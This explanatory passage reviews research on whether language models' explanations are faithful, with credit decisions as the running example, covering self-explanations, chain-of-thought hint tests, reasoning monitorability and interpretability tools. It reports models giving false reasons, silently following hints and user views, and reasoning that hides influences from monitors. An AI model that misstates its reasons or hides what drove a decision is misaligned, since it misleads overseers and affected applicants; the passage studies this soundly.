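The easiest method is to ask the model why it gave its answer, for example why it refused a loan. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reply is not an explanation in the way that the output of LIME or SHAP is. The model produces it like any other text, by predicting one token after another, without looking up the parameters or activations behind the first answer. Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

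Models can also justify decisions they never made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models the outcome of a decision, such as one on a credit application, and asked them to explain it and, for comparison, to justify the opposite outcome in the same case. Changing only the person's name changed the length of the explanation by 30 words on average. Two applicants with identical files and decisions could therefore receive quite different letters. The average counts differences in either direction, so it isn't evidence that one group always got worse explanations.

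Sarkar's argument shows that a language model's explanation of its decision isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but such explanations could still be right much of the time. The same network that used an applicant's age in making the decision also writes the explanation, so whatever made age matter in the decision may well affect the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether each person had heart disease or earned more than $50,000. The models answered and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar person who differed in at most two respects, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers measured

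gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, it would remove 30% of the errors, which counts as a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence, from tasks that resemble credit scoring, that models have some usable information about their own behaviour.

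However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone who had read only the first explanation would have thought that sex played no part. In the income task, changing sex or race was no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading, so the example may not be typical.

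Results for smaller models are worse. AlMarri and colleagues asked four of them whether each numerical field in a loan application would count for or against repayment, or make no difference. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the replies agreed with the model's SHAP values for 25% to 67% of the fields, compared with about 33% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the models relied on what the field names suggested. Their test was also rather indirect, because it asked about each field in general, not about a particular application.

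A model may also give a reason that is plainly false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small models short profiles of several films or people and asked them to choose one and to name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. A lender using such a model could tell an applicant that proof of income was missing when it was in the file.

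When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests that the stated reason mattered. A second group of models did not show this effect. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect when added to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the reason given.

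Larger models seem to be better at explaining their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But one way of prompting made the edits look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful. A lender that chose its prompt by how sensible the explanations sounded could easily end up with less faithful ones.

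### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write a "chain of thought" before their final answer. This has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The reasoning can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The reasoning for a loan decision could be of either kind. A model may need to add up a year of bank transactions in writing, or it may refuse the loan because of two or three striking facts and write a page of analysis after settling on that answer.

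Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added suggestions such as an answer from a supposed expert, or examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models changed their answers to match, but their reasoning did not mention why. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These rates were low but apparently better than those of earlier models,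 since Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models described such influences much more reliably than ordinary ones.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

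| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged rule-breaking hints most often and social pressure least often. In a bank, social pressure might be a note in the file that a senior colleague had doubts about the applicant.

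Young also searched both the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Searching for words is a crude method, but the gap is large, and customers normally see only the answer. A lender that wanted to know why a model refused someone would have to keep the reasoning as well.

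From May 2025, Anthropic's reports on its new models said the hint test was no longer useful because the models now rarely followed hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a blog post on experiments run by an automated research system from Redwood Research, found this was a mistake. It tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a small black square next to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where the square could have changed its answer.

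All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median difference was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models but rarely acknowledged them. For these and other recent commercial models, though, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, because the companies don't release the full text. A lender that buys access to such a model would also see only a summary.

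The measured rates also depend on who judges the reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints, while Young found 75%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. In the Redwood experiments, using Claude 3 Opus as the judge gave a figure close to Chen's, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as far more faithful. Without an agreed standard, a lender could report either figure.

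A hint next to an exam question is also unlike a fact buried in a loan file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by giving 15 models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's own views. The information was either in the user's message or in a document fetched by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views.

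The models' answers matched the user's views in 43% to 58% of cases, however the models got the information about the user. In every model, the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the information. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. A language model that assessed loans would get most of its information from fetched documents, so its reasoning might leave out influences that an applicant would want to know about.

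A model's written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. A lender has a serious problem if the reasoning behind a loan refusal mentions the applicant's religion, even if the rest of the reasoning is unfaithful. But the absence of any mention doesn't show that religion played no part.

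A model's written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model then does. A lender that relied on written reasoning would have to retest it with every new model.

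### Features and circuits

The third approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies the model's internal calculations rather than what the model writes about itself. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations of activations, known as features, that each stand for one thing.

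A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations a as a sum of features:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training penalises the second network for using many at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it, for example, "missed payment". To trace a circuit, they calculate how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones. They check the result by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

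The best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out only the last digit, using features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, the paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

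The school method of addition correctly gives 95, but the model hadn't used it. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from textbooks and to do addition by training on many sums, and nothing in training forced its description to match its calculation. It could likewise explain a loan refusal in terms of affordability, because lenders write that way, whatever had led to the refusal.

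Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation, and they traced that part in a substitute network that imitates the original imperfectly. A person needed hours to understand one circuit, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file can run to thousands of words.

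*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a newer study whose authors include researchers from Anthropic, tested whether internal analysis helps to predict what a model will do. The study first collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", led to this error. When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

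The researchers then gave other AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. Their output usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's output stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

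All three tools had worked in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and then looked for it. Finding an artificial quirk may be easier than explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the agents change the model's activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. Their result is therefore strong evidence against relying on lists of active features, but weaker evidence against circuit tracing, which includes changing activations.

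### Hopes and doubts about internal analysis

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known case for this research in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He hoped that by 2027 the research would make it possible to reliably detect most problems in a model, much as a brain scan finds disease. He also wrote that the inability to see inside models is a legal obstacle to using them for some purposes, such as mortgage assessments, which the law requires lenders to explain.

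He was right that explanation rules stand in the way, but US law requires specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, which doesn't mean anyone has to see inside the model. A lender that could establish those reasons from outside would comply. Even with a complete map of the network, a lender would still have to turn it into a few reasons that an applicant could recognise.

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that internal analysis may prove impractical on its own because a network spreads each of its functions over a vast number of connections. They would rather question a model as a lawyer questions a witness, by changing the assumptions, asking for reasons and looking for contradictions. Like Norvig, they point out that people's accounts of themselves need checking too. They accept that a model could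 pass all these checks and still be unreliable, and that internal analysis remains important for safety.

Their proposal suits a bank's validator better than an applicant, who cannot question the model. It also fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who learned much more from editing the input than from reading activations.

Internal analysis may be more useful for checking the other two kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists several projects from 2026 that compare a model's written reasoning with its features or circuits. The arithmetic example is a simple case, since the circuit showed that the model's account was wrong.

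### A notice of refusal

Suppose a language model reads the refused applicant's file and recommends refusal. A US lender must state the principal reasons, and they must be the factors it actually considered. None of the three kinds of explanation is reliable enough to copy into the notice:

- The model's own account is cheap and already in plain language, but it may cite a fact the model ignored or complain about a document that was in the file.
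- The written reasoning is better evidence, because it comes before the decision and the lender can store it. It can still omit an influence, and many providers release only a summary.
- Internal analysis doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it takes too long for individual applications and doesn't yet produce a ranked list of reasons.

A language model's written reasoning comes closest to giving regulators what they ask for when the lender uses it as a source of possible reasons to test. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) also treats a model's stated reasons as unverified claims. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missed payment in March, the lender can run the model, for example, 30 times with the missed payment in the file and 30 times without it. If refusals fall from 28 to 3 without it, the missed payment was a principal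 reason. If they fall only to 26, the lender should look for another reason.

A lender can afford this. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2. But it can only confirm reasons that someone thinks to test, so an influence missing from the reasoning could stay hidden. The lender would also have to test facts in combination, because either of two facts may be enough on its own for a refusal, and routinely check whether changing an applicant's name or sex affects the decision.

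The test may also show that the model refuses this applicant in only 16 of 30 runs. The notice could then list accurate factors even though another run might well have approved the loan. Turning off random token sampling doesn't fully solve this, because the Redwood researchers found that some commercial models' outputs still varied. A lender could use the majority decision from many runs and refer close cases to a person.

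A simpler arrangement is for the language model not to make the decision. It could extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents, and the applicant could check these figures. The decision could then be based on a points score. Several researchers also propose using a language model to explain the resulting factors in prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) found that models are better suited to describing a ranking that someone can audit than to producing their own.

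Language models can misstate the reasons for a decision even when they are given the output of an explanation method. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gave models SHAP results and asked them to write explanations of unfavourable decisions. In 86% of the cases where a model got the direction of a factor wrong, it presented a favourable factor as a reason against the person. For example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour in German credit data, although it sounds like a disadvantage. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but unfounded reason for a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one.

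US lenders don't need prose explanations, because the notice only has to name the factors, not explain how or why they counted. A lender with a points score can print "missed payment in March" and "debt of €20,000" straight from the score. In the EU, where the applicant can also ask for the procedure behind the decision, the lender could also list the points for each factor and the total needed for approval.
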